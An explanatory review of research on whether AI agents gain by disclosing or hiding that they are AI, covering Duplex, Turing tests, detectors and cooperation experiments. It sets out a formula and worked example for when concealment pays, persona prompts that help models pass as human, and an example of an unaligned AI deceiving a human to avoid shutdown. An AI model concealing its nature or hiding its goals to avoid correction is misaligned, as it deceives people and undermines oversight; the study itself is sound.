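# Incentives for AI agents to disclose that they are AI in mixed human-AI populations

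## What does it mean for an AI agent to disclose, and when would hiding pay?

An AI agent is an AI system that acts and communicates with others, for example by booking tables, answering customers, haggling over a price, or playing a game for money. The people it deals with often cannot tell whether it is an AI. The agent can tell them that it is, or let them take it for a human. Experiments and mathematical models now address which choice earns more, and for whom. A *disclosed agent* is one whose partner has been told that it is an AI, and a *hidden agent* is one whose partner has not, whether the agent keeps quiet or claims to be human. The *deployer* is the person or firm that runs the agent and usually receives what it earns.

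The choice became a public dispute in May 2018, when Google demonstrated Duplex, a system that telephones restaurants and hair salons to make appointments. Leviathan and Matias explained in *Google Duplex* (2018) that the system said "hmm" and "uh" because conversations with these hesitations sounded more familiar and natural in Google's user studies. The same announcement called transparency important and promised experiments to find the right approach. Critics were angry that the people who answered the recorded calls apparently did not know a machine was calling, as Meyer (2018) recounted in *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex's Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*. The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called the performance "horrifying". Two days after the announcement, Google replied that it was designing the product "with disclosure built-in", though according to BuzzFeed News' *Google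 Says Its Human-Sounding Robot Will Identify Itself On Phone Calls*, the company would not say what form the disclosure would take.

When Google began testing with real businesses later that year, Duplex opened each call by identifying itself as the Google Assistant, but it kept the "um"s. A Google vice-president quoted in Scientific American's *How the Testing of Google Duplex Is Coming Along* said that a plain digital voice had led to many hang-ups and unfinished bookings. Those problems came from sounding like a machine, not from being known as one. The businesses in the test had also agreed to take part, so the opening line is unlikely to have surprised them.

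### Forms of disclosure, and which of them deceive

An agent can volunteer that it is an AI, as Duplex did in the later tests, or wait and answer truthfully if its partner asks. It can also stay silent, as Duplex did in the demonstration, or claim to be human, either outright or by adopting a name, an age and a home town.

An AI agent can disclose what it is unprompted or only when asked. Stanford HAI's *The Shibboleth Rule for Artificial Agents* (2021) proposed that every autonomous AI should have to identify itself on request, with a cryptographic token that marks it as artificial, and left open whether some agents should disclose without being asked. A rule that requires disclosure only on request protects only people who think to ask, and few do. In *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), interrogators were explicitly told to work out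 by text which of two partners was human, yet they asked directly in only 19% of games. A receptionist with no reason for suspicion presumably asks less often.

Which of these forms count as deception depends on the definition. Jones and Bergen use the ordinary one, in which deceiving people means causing them to believe something false, here that the model is a real person. A claim to be human clearly counts if the partner believes it. Silence is harder to classify, because the partner may have formed the false belief on their own.

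Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, avoid beliefs and intentions altogether and look at behaviour. They take a signaller, a target, and a fact that the target cannot see, and they suppose that both sides are in equilibrium, meaning that neither could do better by changing its own conduct alone. The signaller then has an incentive to deceive the target about the fact if two conditions hold:

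1. The signaller's strategy changes what the target does, and this influence would disappear if the target could observe the fact directly.
2. The target acts differently from how it would act if it did observe the fact.

The running example is an AI that is equally likely to be aligned or unaligned with a human's wishes. The human can shut it down. An aligned AI gains 1 from helping the human and an unaligned AI loses 1, but either kind gains 10 from staying on and loses 10 if shut down, so both help. The human sees only the help and leaves both kinds running. The unaligned AI's help counts as deception because the human would shut it down if they could see its type.

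The definition covers lies of omission as well as falsehoods, so silence can count as deception. Suppose a receptionist takes a booking from an AI agent that never mentions being one, but would have hung up had she known. The agent then has an incentive to deceive her. If she would have taken the booking anyway, she still holds a false belief, but Ward and colleagues' conditions are not met because her actions didn't depend on it. Their version suits questions about incentives better because it ties deception to the difference in treatment that gives an agent a reason to hide. Its weakness is that it leaves out any wrong in misleading someone who would have acted the same way regardless, and some of Duplex's critics plainly thought misleading people was wrong even then.

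### Whose incentive?

The incentive is usually the deployer's profit. A firm compares what its agent earns by disclosing that it is AI and by hiding it, then instructs the agent to do whichever earns more.

The agent can also acquire something like an incentive of its own from its training objective. If training rewards completed bookings, and bookings fall when the agent says it is an AI, training will favour silence even if nobody chose that outcome. Ward and colleagues cite a negotiating agent that learned to deceive by playing against itself, without anyone designing the tactic. The agent's incentive can differ from the firm's, because a firm with a reputation to protect may lose heavily from an exposure that the training objective did not account for.

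In evolutionary models, a strategy spreads if those who use it earn more. "Incentive" is shorthand for that reproductive success, so agents don't have to want anything to have an incentive.

For now, whether an AI agent hides that it is an AI seems to depend mostly on the deployer's instructions. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded people talking with nine voice systems. The systems often volunteered that they were AI assistants, so the researchers had to instruct them not to, and discarded the conversations in which a system disclosed it anyway. Jones and Bergen likewise remark that a language model with no prompt would fail a Turing test simply because it would admit to being an AI.

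### Three games and a rule for copying

Researchers mostly use a few games, played for real or notional money, to measure how people treat an agent. The payoffs below are illustrative.

In the **prisoner's dilemma**, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate they get 3 each, and if both defect they get 1 each. A player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and leaves the other with 0. Defecting always earns a player more (5 rather than 3 if the other cooperates, 1 rather than 0 if the other defects), but both players do better if both cooperate than if both defect. If people cooperate less with a partner they know to be an AI, disclosure lowers the average payoff of an agent that always cooperates from 3 towards 0.

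In the **trust game**, an investor chooses how much of a sum to send to a trustee. The experimenter triples that amount, and the trustee chooses how much to return. For example, if the investor sends all of 10, the trustee receives 30 and can return 15, leaving both with 15. An investor who expects nothing back keeps the 10, and the trustee gets nothing. The amount sent directly measures trust, so the game is well suited to detecting any cost of disclosure.

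In the **ultimatum game**, a proposer offers a responder a share of 10 units. If the responder refuses, both get nothing. A responder who cared only about money would accept 1, but real people often refuse small offers. The smallest share a responder will accept is their *acceptance threshold*. If the threshold is 3, the proposer does best by offering exactly 3 and keeping 7. If the same responder demands 4 from a known AI, an AI proposer that discloses can keep only 6.

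Evolutionary models take games like these and add *social learning*, in which people copy the strategies of others who earn more. In a common version, a player compares their own payoff with that of someone picked at random and copies that person's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e<sup>−βΔ</sup>). Here Δ is the other's payoff minus the player's own, and β, the intensity of selection, sets how strongly payoffs matter. If the other person earns 2 more and β = 1, the player copies with probability 0.88; if β = 0, the probability is always 0.5. AI agents need not learn in these models. Han, Leibo and colleagues (2026) describe in *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* how a typical model places agents with fixed behaviour among humans who adapt, and how even a small fraction of such agents can shift what the humans do. They write that it is still an open question how to represent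 changing transparency rules in these models.

### When hiding pays

Let H be the payoff when the partner takes the agent for a human, and A the payoff when the partner knows it is an AI. The difference H − A is the *disclosure penalty*. Its size has to be measured and varies a good deal with the setting. Let d be the chance that the partner finds out, and L the further loss when that happens, such as anger, a cancelled order, bad press, or a fine where the law requires disclosure.

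A disclosed agent gets A. A hidden agent gets H with probability 1 − d, and with probability d it falls back to A and loses L as well. Its expected payoff is

(1 − d)H + d(A − L).

Subtract A and rearrange, and hiding pays when

**(1 − d)(H − A) > dL.**

For example, an agent might book tables by text message, with each booking worth 10 to its deployer. Restaurants accept 80% of requests they believe come from a human and 50% of those they know come from an AI, so H = 8 and A = 5. If one restaurant in five discovers the AI, and the loss L is then 4, the expected gain from hiding is 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 and the expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8. Hiding is therefore worth 1.6 more per request than disclosing. The break-even chance of discovery is (H − A)/(H − A + L) = 3/7, or about 43%. If the loss were 27, it would be 10%.

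If A equals or exceeds H, then H − A is zero or negative, so the left side cannot be positive. The right side cannot be negative as long as discovery never benefits the agent. The inequality therefore fails for every value of d, and hiding cannot be better than disclosing, even for an agent that nobody could ever detect. The shibboleth proposal from Stanford HAI suggests this might happen in some settings, since people could grow to prefer partners who are tirelessly polite and attentive.

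The formula treats its four quantities as fixed, but they can change. An agent with a 5% chance of exposure in each encounter has a 64% chance of at least one exposure over twenty encounters, so hiding is riskier in a long relationship than in a single phone call. L can also extend well beyond the partner who finds out, as Google learned from a handful of recordings. H depends on what partners assume about someone who says nothing, and that assumption must change as hidden agents become common.

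### Can agents pass as human?

Turing tests bear most directly on d. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants took a two-party test, chatting by text with one partner for five minutes. They judged GPT-4 to be human 54% of the time, against 22% for ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s. They judged actual humans to be human only 67% of the time, so they mistook a person for an AI in about a third of cases.

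The 2026 test by Jones and Bergen is stricter. Each interrogator chatted with a human and an AI on a split screen for up to five minutes, then had to say which was the human. The AI won if the interrogator chose it, so guessing would give it a win rate of 50%. The main studies used 126 undergraduates and 158 online workers, who played 1,023 games. GPT-4.5 won 73% of its games when instructed to act as an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Llama-3.1-405B won 56% with the same persona. When the instructions told the models only to convince the interrogator that they were human, GPT-4.5 won 36% and Llama 38%. ELIZA won 23%. In a follow-up with fifteen-minute chats, GPT-5 won 59% with the persona and Llama 56%. Neither the extra time nor familiarity with chatbots enabled interrogators to identify the human reliably.

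The result extends to Finnish. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, expected Finnish judges to detect ChatGPT 5.2, because Finnish is scarce in training data and its spoken form differs sharply from the written one. They let the model write its own role instructions and set no time limit. Of 36 judges, 17 identified the human correctly, 16 chose wrongly and 3 were undecided. Judges who took colloquial language as a sign of a human did worse than chance. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate ability to detect the model.

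AI agents pass as human less often in other settings. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (Di Maio, Guidi and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of three-minute group chats with four participants per room. People mostly told the agents apart from humans, though some agents passed, and the trial had only 17 humans. Voice systems did even worse. Li and colleagues played recorded conversations to 397 listeners, who judged the nine voice systems to be human between 7% and 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real speakers in English and 70% in Chinese. Listeners recognized the systems by their flat rhythm and intonation and their lack of emotional expression, and hardly at all by what they said. Those judgments date from before mid-September 2025, and voice systems may have improved in the year since.

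None of these percentages directly measures d. Interrogators in a Turing test know that a machine is present and are looking for it, whereas a restaurant answering messages is not looking for one, so the tests probably overstate how often ordinary partners notice. The tests also require a guess, but a partner's private suspicion does not expose the agent. But partners can also learn the truth from a leak or from software, which no conversation test captures.

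Software already detects AI agents much better than people do. *Inverse Turing Bench* (Hager, Rathi and colleagues, 2026) took 557 pairs of transcripts from Jones and Bergen's games and asked automated judges which conversation in each pair was between two humans. The human interrogators had been right 55% of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 78% of the time, and GPTZero, a commercial detector of machine-written text, 89%. The slang-using persona lowered accuracy to 40% for the human interrogators and 59% for Opus but made little difference to GPTZero. The agents in those transcripts are older than the detectors, which inflates the detectors' scores. Choosing between two transcripts is also easier than classifying one, and GPTZero's accuracy on single conversations was 77%. If a restaurant ran its messages through such a detector and caught AI senders at that rate, d in the booking example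 would rise from 0.2 to 0.77. Hiding would then lose money, because the left side of the inequality would be 0.69 and the right side 3.08.

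## How do people treat a partner they know is an AI?

An agent can benefit from hiding that it is an AI only if there is a disclosure penalty, so the first thing to measure is H − A. This requires using the same agent and changing only whether its partner believes it is a human or an AI. Comparing a disclosed agent with a human partner can't isolate the penalty, because people may cooperate less with the agent due to the label or because it played worse.

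### The 2019 benchmark

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019), in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*, separated the two explanations by misinforming about half of their participants. They recruited 698 people online, and each played at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma with one partner. The partner was either another person or S++, a learning algorithm that chose moves and could not talk. The experimenters told some participants the truth about their partner and told the others the opposite, which produced four groups:

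| Actual partner | Told "human" | Told "bot" |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 170 participants | 180 participants |
| S++ | 160 participants | 188 participants |

In the bottom row, the same algorithm plays under two labels, so the difference between the two cells in that row is the disclosure penalty. The difference between the rows comes from how the partner actually behaved.

S++ behaved like a good partner, rewarding cooperation, forgiving an occasional lapse and punishing prolonged defection. People cooperated in 46% of rounds with S++ and 41% with humans, averaged over both labels. Cooperation between humans declined as the game went on, while S++ kept its partners' cooperation steady.

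Labeling the partner a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points. People cooperated more with S++ than with a human when they didn't know which they were playing, but less when they did know. The gap closed only late in the game, because cooperation between humans had fallen by then. The label probably also reduced participants' earnings, since those who cooperated more with S++ tended to earn more (a correlation of 0.58).

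In the first round, there was no detectable difference in how generous people were with partners labeled as bots and partners labeled as humans. In the second and third rounds, people reciprocated less with supposed bots, even after the researchers controlled for the partner's earlier moves.

The gap did not close over 50 rounds, although S++ kept cooperating with partners who cooperated. The algorithm's own learning may be part of the reason. S++ starts out expecting the payoff from mutual cooperation and lowers that expectation when its partner defects, and the lower the expectation, the less it does to restore mutual cooperation. Its expectations fell further when participants were told it was an AI, so the later rounds mix people's prejudice with the algorithm's reaction to it, and the early rounds measure prejudice better. Participants also could not switch partners, and trust can recover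 when people choose whom they deal with.

Ishowo-Oloko and colleagues also tried to persuade people to drop this prejudice. They told another 190 participants that their partner was a bot and that, according to the data, people did better when they treated it like a human. These participants behaved essentially the same as those who did not get this advice.

The researchers then asked whether people might accept hidden bots to improve cooperation, much as orchestras hold auditions behind a screen to keep prejudice out of hiring. A bot cannot ask its partner for permission to pass as human, because the question would reveal that it is a bot, so people would have to agree to a general policy beforehand.

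### ChatGPT in five one-shot games

In the first large test, the penalty had not faded since 2019, even though language models can talk and many people now use them. Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues (2025), in *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, used an early version of ChatGPT, dated 30 January 2023. Their 3,552 participants were 2,905 players and 647 people who tried to tell human decisions from ChatGPT's. ChatGPT decided in place of a real participant, who received whatever it earned and so was in roughly the same position as a deployer.

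Two of the five games are new to this report. In the stag hunt, both players earn most if both cooperate, but a player who cooperates alone earns least. In the coordination game, both earn more if they pick the same planet from a list of five. When the use of ChatGPT was disclosed, each player gave two answers for every decision, one for a human partner and one for ChatGPT. Players saw no results until the end, so the two answers could differ only because of the label.

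| Decision | Towards a human | Towards ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma: cooperate | 56% | 49% |
| Stag hunt: cooperate | 76% | 70% |
| Coordination game: pick the most common planet | 69% | 60% |
| Trust game: send money | 74% | 62% |
| Trust game: amount returned, out of 6 | 2.55 | 2.35 |
| Ultimatum game: offer, out of 10 | 4.81 | 4.53 |
| Ultimatum game: acceptance threshold, out of 10 | 4.12 | 4.17 |

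People treated ChatGPT worse than humans in every row, but how much worse varies a lot. In this prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates earns 5 if the other player also cooperates and 1 if not. ChatGPT always cooperated, and people cooperated with it 49% of the time, so the person it played for could expect 0.49 × 5 + 0.51 × 1 = 2.96. At the 56% rate shown to humans, the payoff would have been 3.24, so disclosure reduced it by about 9%. In the ultimatum game, the acceptance threshold rose by only 0.05, so an AI proposer loses almost nothing by disclosing.

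Asking for both answers side by side probably encouraged people to draw a distinction, which may have made the numbers somewhat too large. Familiarity didn't explain the gap, since people who had used ChatGPT before penalized it about as much as those who hadn't. Letting ChatGPT imitate the preferences of the person it represented made no difference either.

Another group of players made a single decision without knowing whether their partner was a human or ChatGPT. They treated the unknown partner like a human in every game, even though they expected others to hand decisions to ChatGPT. Participants in this condition handed over 41% of their decisions. In these games, suspicion alone did not hurt the agent, which got the full H by staying silent, without claiming to be human. Participants handed over slightly fewer decisions, 38%, when the partner would find out, perhaps because they foresaw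 the penalty.

Despite the penalty, bringing in ChatGPT raised average payoffs in the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt, because it cooperated more reliably than people did. Most of that gain went to the other player, and the label lowered the payoff of the person ChatGPT represented.

### When the agent can talk

In Dvorak and colleagues' experiment, players met each partner once and exchanged no messages. *Playing Against the Machine* (Anwar and Georgalos, 2026) studied repeated play and allowed messages, using a much newer model, GPT-5.2. Its 234 participants played seven repeated prisoner's dilemmas in a laboratory. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another, so a game lasted five rounds on average. Everyone who faced the AI knew it was an AI.

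Without any conversation, participants cooperated with GPT-5.2 in 49% of rounds. One chat of up to three minutes before the first round raised that to 84%, and chatting before every round raised it to 85%. In a fourth group, people chatted with another human before every round and cooperated in 76% of rounds. With a chat before every round, cooperation was 8.4 points higher with the AI than with a human (p = 0.051), though the gap shrank to 3 points in the last three games. Anwar and Georgalos find no penalty for AI partners once the partners can talk.

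That conclusion is a little too strong if the penalty means H − A. GPT-5.2 cooperated in the first round of about 90% or more of its games and was rarely the first to defect, so it was a more dependable partner than most humans. Its good behaviour could have outweighed any harm from being labelled an AI, and it might have done even better if people had thought it was human. The experiment didn't test this, because nobody who played GPT-5.2 believed it was human.

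The groups also played at different sites. Those that chatted with the AI played in Lancaster, while the silent group and the human pairs played in Birmingham, so both headline comparisons are also comparisons between two laboratories. Anwar and Georgalos expect this not to matter, because both laboratories recruit similar students by the same procedures. The 35-point effect of conversation would probably remain if everyone had played in the same city, but the 8-point difference might not.

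The experiment had no human pairs without chat, so it is unclear whether the silent agent's 49% reflects a penalty at all. An earlier experiment between humans by Dvorak and Fehrler, with the same nominal payoffs, recorded only 26%. But its players saw each other's moves through a noisy signal, which makes cooperation riskier, and Anwar and Georgalos rightly decline to compare the two levels.

Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, found that conversation isn't always enough to overcome the "machine penalty", the usual name in this literature for lower cooperation with machines than with humans. In their experiment, 1,152 participants played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with a new partner each round, and exchanged messages before every choice. Some played with humans, and others with one of three kinds of language-model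 agent, all disclosed as AI: selfish, always helpful, or "fair", meaning it weighed the common interest but put its own slightly first.

People cooperated with the fair agents about as much as with humans. They agreed to cooperate with the fair agents more often but also broke those agreements more often, and the two differences roughly cancelled out. They cooperated less with the selfish agents, and also less with the helpful ones, even though the helpful agents consistently kept their promises.

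Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without telling participants what their partners were, and the main results stayed the same. The helpful agents evidently still fell short without disclosure. Either people took advantage of any partner who always cooperated, or they recognized the agents from their messages. In both cases, disclosure alone cannot explain the shortfall.

### One AI among several people

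All these games have two players, so people know whom they are rewarding or letting down, which can be harder to tell in a group. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human–AI Cooperation* (Mutzner, Yasseri and Rauhut, 2026) studied a public goods game, in which players decide how much to pay into a common pot. Each group had three humans and a simple program. Everyone received 100 tokens a round, and the experimenters multiplied the pot by 1.5 and split it equally among the four. A player got back only 0.375 of each token they put in, so each player earned more by keeping everything, but the group as a whole earned the most if everyone contributed everything.

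The researchers told some groups that the fourth player was human and others that it was an AI. As in the 2019 experiment, they varied the program's behaviour independently of the label. The program contributed everything, contributed nothing, or matched the group's previous average.

Across 236 participants and ten rounds, the label made almost no difference to contributions. People in the AI-labelled groups contributed 0.4 fewer tokens on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 3.75 fewer to 2.95 more. A formal test ruled out a difference of 5 tokens or more, but Mutzner and colleagues chose the 5-token margin after registering their plan. The test also treated participants as independent although three shared each group, so the real uncertainty is probably greater. The label had no detectable effect on choices in a one-off prisoner's dilemma that followed, or on what people thought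 others ought to contribute.

Participants saw only the group's total after each round and could not tell who had given what, which helps explain this null result and limits how far it applies. Contributions also followed much the same path whether the program contributed 100 tokens every round or none, so participants were unlikely to react to whether the fourth player was a human or a program. Giving less would also have hurt each participant's two human partners. Mutzner and colleagues point to work by Makovi and colleagues that did find a penalty in groups whose members believed all their partners were machines.

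An agent that contributes anonymously to a mostly human group may therefore lose little by disclosing that it is an AI. Agents that bargain one to one or sell cannot count on this, and a selling agent may lose the sale if it discloses.

### Why people hold back

People might cooperate less with an AI because they expect it to let them down, because they don't mind letting it down, or because they think it reasons better than they do. Dvorak and colleagues' games help separate the first two explanations.

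In their stag hunt, a player who cooperates earns 8 if the other does too and 1 otherwise, while a player who defects earns 5 if the other cooperates and 4 otherwise. Cooperating earns more on average whenever the other player is more than 50% likely to cooperate. Since exploiting a cooperator earns less than cooperating, the drop from 76% to 70% points to doubt about what ChatGPT would do. In the trust game, by contrast, the second player decides how much to return after the first has sent the money, and so has nothing left to predict. Returning 2.35 instead of 2.55 means caring less about what the other player gets.

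So both causes were present. Afterwards, participants rated ChatGPT slightly less trustworthy and cooperative than humans, at 2.08 against 2.25 on a scale from 0 to 4. Their doubts were justified in the trust game, where ChatGPT returned little, but not in the stag hunt or the prisoner's dilemma, where it always cooperated.

According to an abstract published by the NOMIS Foundation, *Algorithm exploitation* (Karpus, Krüger and colleagues, 2021) reports nine experiments based on four classic games and a new one designed to test reciprocity. People predicted that AI partners would cooperate as much as humans, but they still cooperated less with AI when doing so served their own interests. They felt guilty about exploiting humans but not about exploiting AI. The 2019 experiment fits this account well, since its participants made no detectable distinction between partners in the first round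 and then failed to repay a supposed bot's cooperation.

The two studies disagree about expectations, though perhaps not by much. The difference in Dvorak and colleagues' ratings was only 0.17 points, which a smaller experiment could easily miss. Karpus and colleagues also collected their data before ChatGPT existed, so their participants may have imagined a different sort of AI.

Participants returned less money to ChatGPT than to a human partner and said they cared less about equality when ChatGPT made the decision, even though a real person received what it earned. The lack of guilt therefore seems to extend to the person behind the agent, which is bad for deployers, and isn't explained by a machine having no use for money.

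In a follow-up, *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries* (2025), people in the United States cooperated less with AI agents than with humans, while people in Japan cooperated with both about equally. H − A may therefore differ between markets for the same agent.

Evidence for the third cause, belief in the AI's reasoning, comes from a guessing game. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, asked 72 students to pick a number from 0 to 100. The player closest to two-thirds of the average of three players' numbers won. If the others choose at random, the average is about 50 and the best guess is around 33. If the others work that out too, the best guess falls to about 22, and so on down to 0. Players choose lower numbers when they expect the others to take more of these steps.

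The students chose 29 on average against two other students, and 23 against ChatGPT 3.5 and Claude 2. The share who chose 0 rose from 4.2% against students to 15.3% against the models. Of the 11 who chose 0 against the models, six said the models would reason their way to 0, and four said the models would cooperate by choosing the same number and sharing the prize.

Both models had chosen 50, so any guess below 50 would have beaten them, and overrating them did not hurt the students' results. The evidence is also fairly thin. Everyone played against humans first, and some may have understood the game better by the time they played the models. When Barak and Costa-Gomes left out the one session that opened with the human version, the difference in average guesses was no longer statistically significant.

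### Which of these reasons could a better agent remove?

Doubt about what an AI partner will do looks the easiest to remove, because the agent can state its plan and follow it. In Anwar and Georgalos's silent condition, GPT-5.2 mostly played tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying its partner's last move. Against tit-for-tat, a participant who always cooperates earns 30 points a round, or 150 in an average game. One who always defects earns 37 in the first round and 17 in each later round, or about 105. Yet Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of participants in that condition followed an always-defect strategy.

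Anwar and Georgalos interpret defection against an AI that opens cooperatively as exploitation of a benevolent machine. But constant defection was a poor way to exploit this agent. It seems more likely that many participants didn't know how the agent would respond, or didn't believe it would cooperate. Once participants could talk to it, the estimated share who always defected fell to between 2% and 6%. The advice that failed in 2019 told people only that they would do better if they treated the bot like a human, not how the bot would respond if they did.

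Making the agent kinder will not make people feel guilty about exploiting it. Participants rated Wang and colleagues' helpful agents, which kept their word, as more trustworthy and likeable than humans, but still cooperated with them less. Ophelia Deroy, the senior author of the 2021 study, made the same point in LMU's *Humans are ready to take advantage of benevolent AI*, saying that people who realize a robot will always cooperate will use it for their own ends. Her example was self-driving cars, which could end up stuck in their own traffic jams if human drivers never let them in.

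An agent can discourage exploitation by retaliating. GPT-5.2 stopped cooperating with participants who defected, and in games without chat it usually didn't cooperate again. This only works if the two sides meet again. An agent that books a single restaurant table has no later chance to retaliate, so its deployer may still bear whatever part of the penalty comes from people's lack of guilt about exploiting an AI.

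If people penalize an agent because they believe it reasons well, better reasoning can't remove the penalty and might increase it. The textbook answer in a one-off prisoner's dilemma is to defect, so people who expect their partner to reason perfectly have a further reason to defect too. But in Wang and colleagues' experiment, participants who thought their AI partner was more intelligent tended to cooperate with it more, and perceived intelligence predicted cooperation better than perceived trustworthiness did. This is only a correlation, and participants may have rated partners as more intelligent because they had already got on well with them.

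## Can a disclosed agent overcome distrust through experience?

In the 2019 prisoner's dilemma experiment, fifty rounds with a well-behaved algorithm did not remove the disclosure penalty. But unlike customers in most markets, the participants could not switch partners. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), people repeatedly chose between human and AI partners. Disclosure initially made people less likely to choose the AI agents, but they later chose disclosed agents more often than humans.

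### A trust game with two candidates

The experiment adds competition to the trust game. A *selector* has 10 points and meets two *candidates*. The selector can keep the points or give all 10 to one candidate, who receives 30 and decides how many to return. The other candidate gets nothing. The selector therefore gains from investing only if the chosen candidate returns more than 10.

Before deciding, the selector asks the candidates a question, such as how much they will return, and each writes a reply. The candidates set their returns without knowing whom the selector has picked. The selector then predicts both returns, and everyone sees all three players' decisions, apparently including what the rejected candidate would have returned. That makes learning easier than in an ordinary market, where customers don't find out how a firm they turned down would have performed.

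Each mixed group had five human selectors, five human candidates and five agents running the May 2024 version of GPT-4o. The agents received the rules and a persona, but no strategy and no memory of earlier rounds. The same three players never met twice, so candidates could not build personal reputations, and selectors could learn only how humans or agents behave in general. The three studies had 975 human participants, with 15 groups in each condition.

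### Hidden agents get no credit for their generosity

In the first study, participants did not know whether their group contained agents. The agents returned 19.1 points on average and the human candidates 11.4. Investing in an agent therefore nearly doubled a selector's money, while investing in a human barely increased it. Yet selectors who invested chose a human 53% of the time, which is not significantly different from an even split.

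The agents' replies were quite easy to tell apart from humans'. They averaged 120 characters, against 48 for humans, even though the agents were instructed to write only one sentence. A selector who picked the longer reply every time would have earned more than the real selectors did. Participants' suspicions were a poor indicator of whether agents were present. In groups with agents, 83% of participants thought afterwards that their group had contained at least one, but so did 55% in groups with none.

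Selectors expected similar returns from both kinds of candidate, 12.8 points from humans and 13.7 from agents. They overestimated humans by 1.4 points and underestimated agents by 5.4. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives*, a conference paper by Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues on the first two studies, reports that the error about humans grew over the rounds. Selectors' predictions of human returns were about right in the first round, but by the last they expected 13.7 points from humans and would have received 9.7, less than if they had kept their money.

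Selectors credited humans with the agents' generosity and thought less of the agents when humans disappointed them, which Jiang and colleagues call misattribution. A generous agent that does not disclose that it is AI therefore improves its human competitors' reputation and harms its own. An agent stingier than most humans should benefit from the same confusion, though the experiment did not include one.

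### Disclosed agents start behind and finish ahead

In the second study, the researchers told all participants that some candidates might be bots. In half of the groups, icons also showed whether each candidate was human or AI.

In the first two of ten rounds, a disclosed agent had a 0.36 chance of winning the selector's investment, compared with 0.53 for a human candidate. In the last five rounds the order reversed, with 0.54 for agents and 0.39 for humans. Both differences are barely statistically significant (p = 0.038 and p = 0.045), so their exact sizes are uncertain, but the same reversal appeared in the third study with new groups.

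Selectors also benefited from the labels. They earned 3.9 points a round less than the best available choice would have given them when agents were hidden, but only 2.7 less when agents were disclosed.

In the first two rounds, selectors preferred humans even though they expected more points from disclosed agents (13.7) than from humans (12.1), so low expectations don't explain the agents' slow start. By the final round, selectors expected 18.2 points from agents and 13.4 from humans. Their aversion to agents may never have faded, and the agents may simply have become too profitable to turn down. If so, an agent only slightly more generous than its human competitors might never catch up. The experiment can't test this because the agents' generosity hardly varied.

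### How the label changes learning

To explain these results, Jiang and colleagues used the Rescorla–Wagner model, a standard account of how people learn from rewards. After each investment, the selector corrects their expectation by a fraction α of the surprise:

**new expectation = old expectation + α × (actual return − old expectation).**

In the extended model, a surprise from a human can also change what the selector expects from agents, and vice versa. The model therefore has four learning rates, two for updating expectations about the kind of candidate that caused the surprise and two for updating expectations about the other kind.

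Suppose a selector expects 13 points from everyone, humans return 11, agents return 19, and α is 0.3. The selector invests in a human and receives 11, so the expectation for humans falls to 12.4. If the selector can't tell the two kinds apart, the expectation for agents falls to 12.4 as well. When the selector then invests in an agent and receives 19, both expectations rise to about 14.4. The two expectations stay equal however many investments follow, so the selector has no reason to prefer agents. With labels and no spillover, the expectation for agents rises towards 19 and reaches 18 after five investments in them.

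The fitted model behaved much like this. When agents were hidden, experience with humans affected what selectors expected from agents, and vice versa. When agents were disclosed, disappointments with humans hardly affected what selectors expected from agents. The agents' generosity still raised expectations of humans somewhat in the second study, but not in the third. Jiang and colleagues also tested a simpler model with one expectation for all candidates. The full model predicted the behaviour of new groups better than the simpler one only when agents were disclosed, which suggests that selectors formed separate expectations only when they had labels.

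Labels also made the agents' promises more valuable. Agents that promised a specific return generally paid it, whereas humans tended to pay less than they had promised, especially later in the game. Selectors learned that the agents' promises were reliable only with labels, when they came to expect agents to pay what they had promised and discounted only the humans' promises.

### Hidden agents also overtake humans in a longer game

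The third study extended the game to 18 rounds, and this time hidden agents overtook humans as well. In the second half, a hidden agent had a 0.50 chance of winning the investment, compared with 0.41 for a human.

This doesn't mean that selectors had learned to recognize the agents. In both conditions, they invested in humans less often as the game went on. They moved their points to agents when labels were shown, but increasingly kept their points when there were no labels. Selectors who predicted less accurately were more likely to keep their points, which suggests that they did so because they didn't know whom to trust.

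The withdrawal was fairly small, as selectors still invested in 91% of rounds in the second half. This share is the sum of the two chances, because each group had equal numbers of agents and human candidates and every candidate faced a selector in every round. Trust in unlabelled partners had weakened, but it was far from the collapse that some evolutionary models predict.

Human candidates fared worse in the longer game. In the second study, they had made up for winning fewer investments by returning less when they won. Over 18 rounds, returning less was no longer enough to make up the difference, and their earnings fell in the second half whether or not the agents were disclosed.

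### How long before disclosure pays?

A candidate that wins more investments doesn't necessarily earn more, because its expected earnings per round are its chance of winning the investment multiplied by what it keeps, which is 30 minus its return. In the second study, disclosed agents returned 19.2 points and kept 10.8. Hidden agents returned 18.9, kept 11.1, and won half of the investments that selectors made. The table uses an assumed investment rate of 90% of rounds for selectors facing hidden agents. In the first study, the rate was 86%.

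| Second study | Chance of winning the investment | Points kept | Expected earnings per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosed agent, rounds 1–2 | 0.36 | 10.8 | 3.9 |
| Disclosed agent, rounds 6–10 | 0.54 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Hidden agent, average round | 0.45 | 11.1 | 5.0 |

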